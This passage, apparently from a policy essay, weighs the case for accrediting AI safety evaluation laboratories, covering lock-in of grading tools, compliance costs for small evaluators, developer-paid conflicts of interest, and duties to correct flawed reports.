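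Critics also worry that early standards will preserve poor practice. If a regulator had written StrongREJECT into a rule, evaluators might still have to use it even though JADES agreed with people more often in Mu's tests. ISO/IEC 17025 poses less risk because laboratories can choose their methods. The greater risk comes from laws and contracts that name a single tool, and from assessors who prefer methods they have seen before. A regulator could instead specify the property to be measured and the largest acceptable uncertainty, and let laboratories choose the method.

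Accreditation would take more staff time per assessment at laboratories that do few assessments. Suppose it takes 1,000 staff hours a year (an invented figure) for audits, records and control items, and each assessment also needs 150 hours of expert labelling. A laboratory with 50 assessments a year would spend 170 hours on each, while one with five would spend 350. Small evaluators might leave the market, and the remaining ones could have close ties to the developers. Shared reference sets would reduce the work, and Kalkar and colleagues would let a small organisation use detailed protocols and conflict declarations in place of a compliance team, but neither measure would remove the difference entirely.

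Accreditation also doesn't change who pays the laboratory. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and could try another agency if they disliked the rating. The government's designation didn't stop the agencies from giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators. That would need legislation, and an accreditor can't impose it.

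These objections are good reasons to refuse the broad scope, but they are weaker against the narrow one, because accreditation improves a laboratory in ways that don't depend on settling what counts as harm. An accredited laboratory has to keep records that would let someone else repeat the test, answer complaints, audit itself and disclose its conflicts of interest to an outsider.

An accredited laboratory also has to follow up its mistakes. Suppose it discovers in March that its parser has been counting unreadable replies as safe since January, including 30 of the 1,000 in the developer's report. It has to work out which reports are affected, withdraw or correct them where necessary, and tell the customers, whereas an unaccredited laboratory could fix the code and say nothing. If all 30 responses were harmful, the developer's rate could rise from 8.2% to 11.2%, over the 10% limit.
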